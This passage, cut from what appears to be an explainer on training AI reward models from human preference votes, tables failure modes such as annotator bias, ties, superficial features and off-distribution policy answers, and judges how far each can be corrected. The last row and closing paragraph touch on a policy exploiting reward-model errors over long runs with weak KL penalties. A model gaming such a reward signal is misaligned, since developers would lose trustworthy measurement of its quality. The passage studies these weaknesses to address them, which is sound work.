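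|---|---|---|
| A close vote becomes a large score gap | Can change it, by fitting vote shares | A training algorithm that preserves the size of the gap |
| Equally good answers get different scores | Can change it, by learning from ties or sorting scores into classes | Pairs that annotators judged to be equal |
| A rare answer wins or loses by luck | Can only dampen it | More verdicts on that kind of answer |
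| Most annotators share a bias, but some dissent | Can only dampen it, by keeping the gap small | Better-informed annotators, or a separate penalty |
| All annotators share a bias | Cannot correct it | Fact checks, or a separate penalty |
| A superficial feature always accompanies quality | Cannot correct it | Comparisons that separate the two |
| The policy writes answers unlike those in the data | Cannot correct it reliably | Fresh judgements of the policy's own answers |
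| A harmless habit spreads to most answers | Cannot correct it | A signal that covers many answers at once |

Dampening an error may be enough for a short training run with a strong KL penalty. For a long run with a weak penalty, a developer whose annotators share a bias needs a reward signal that doesn't come from them.
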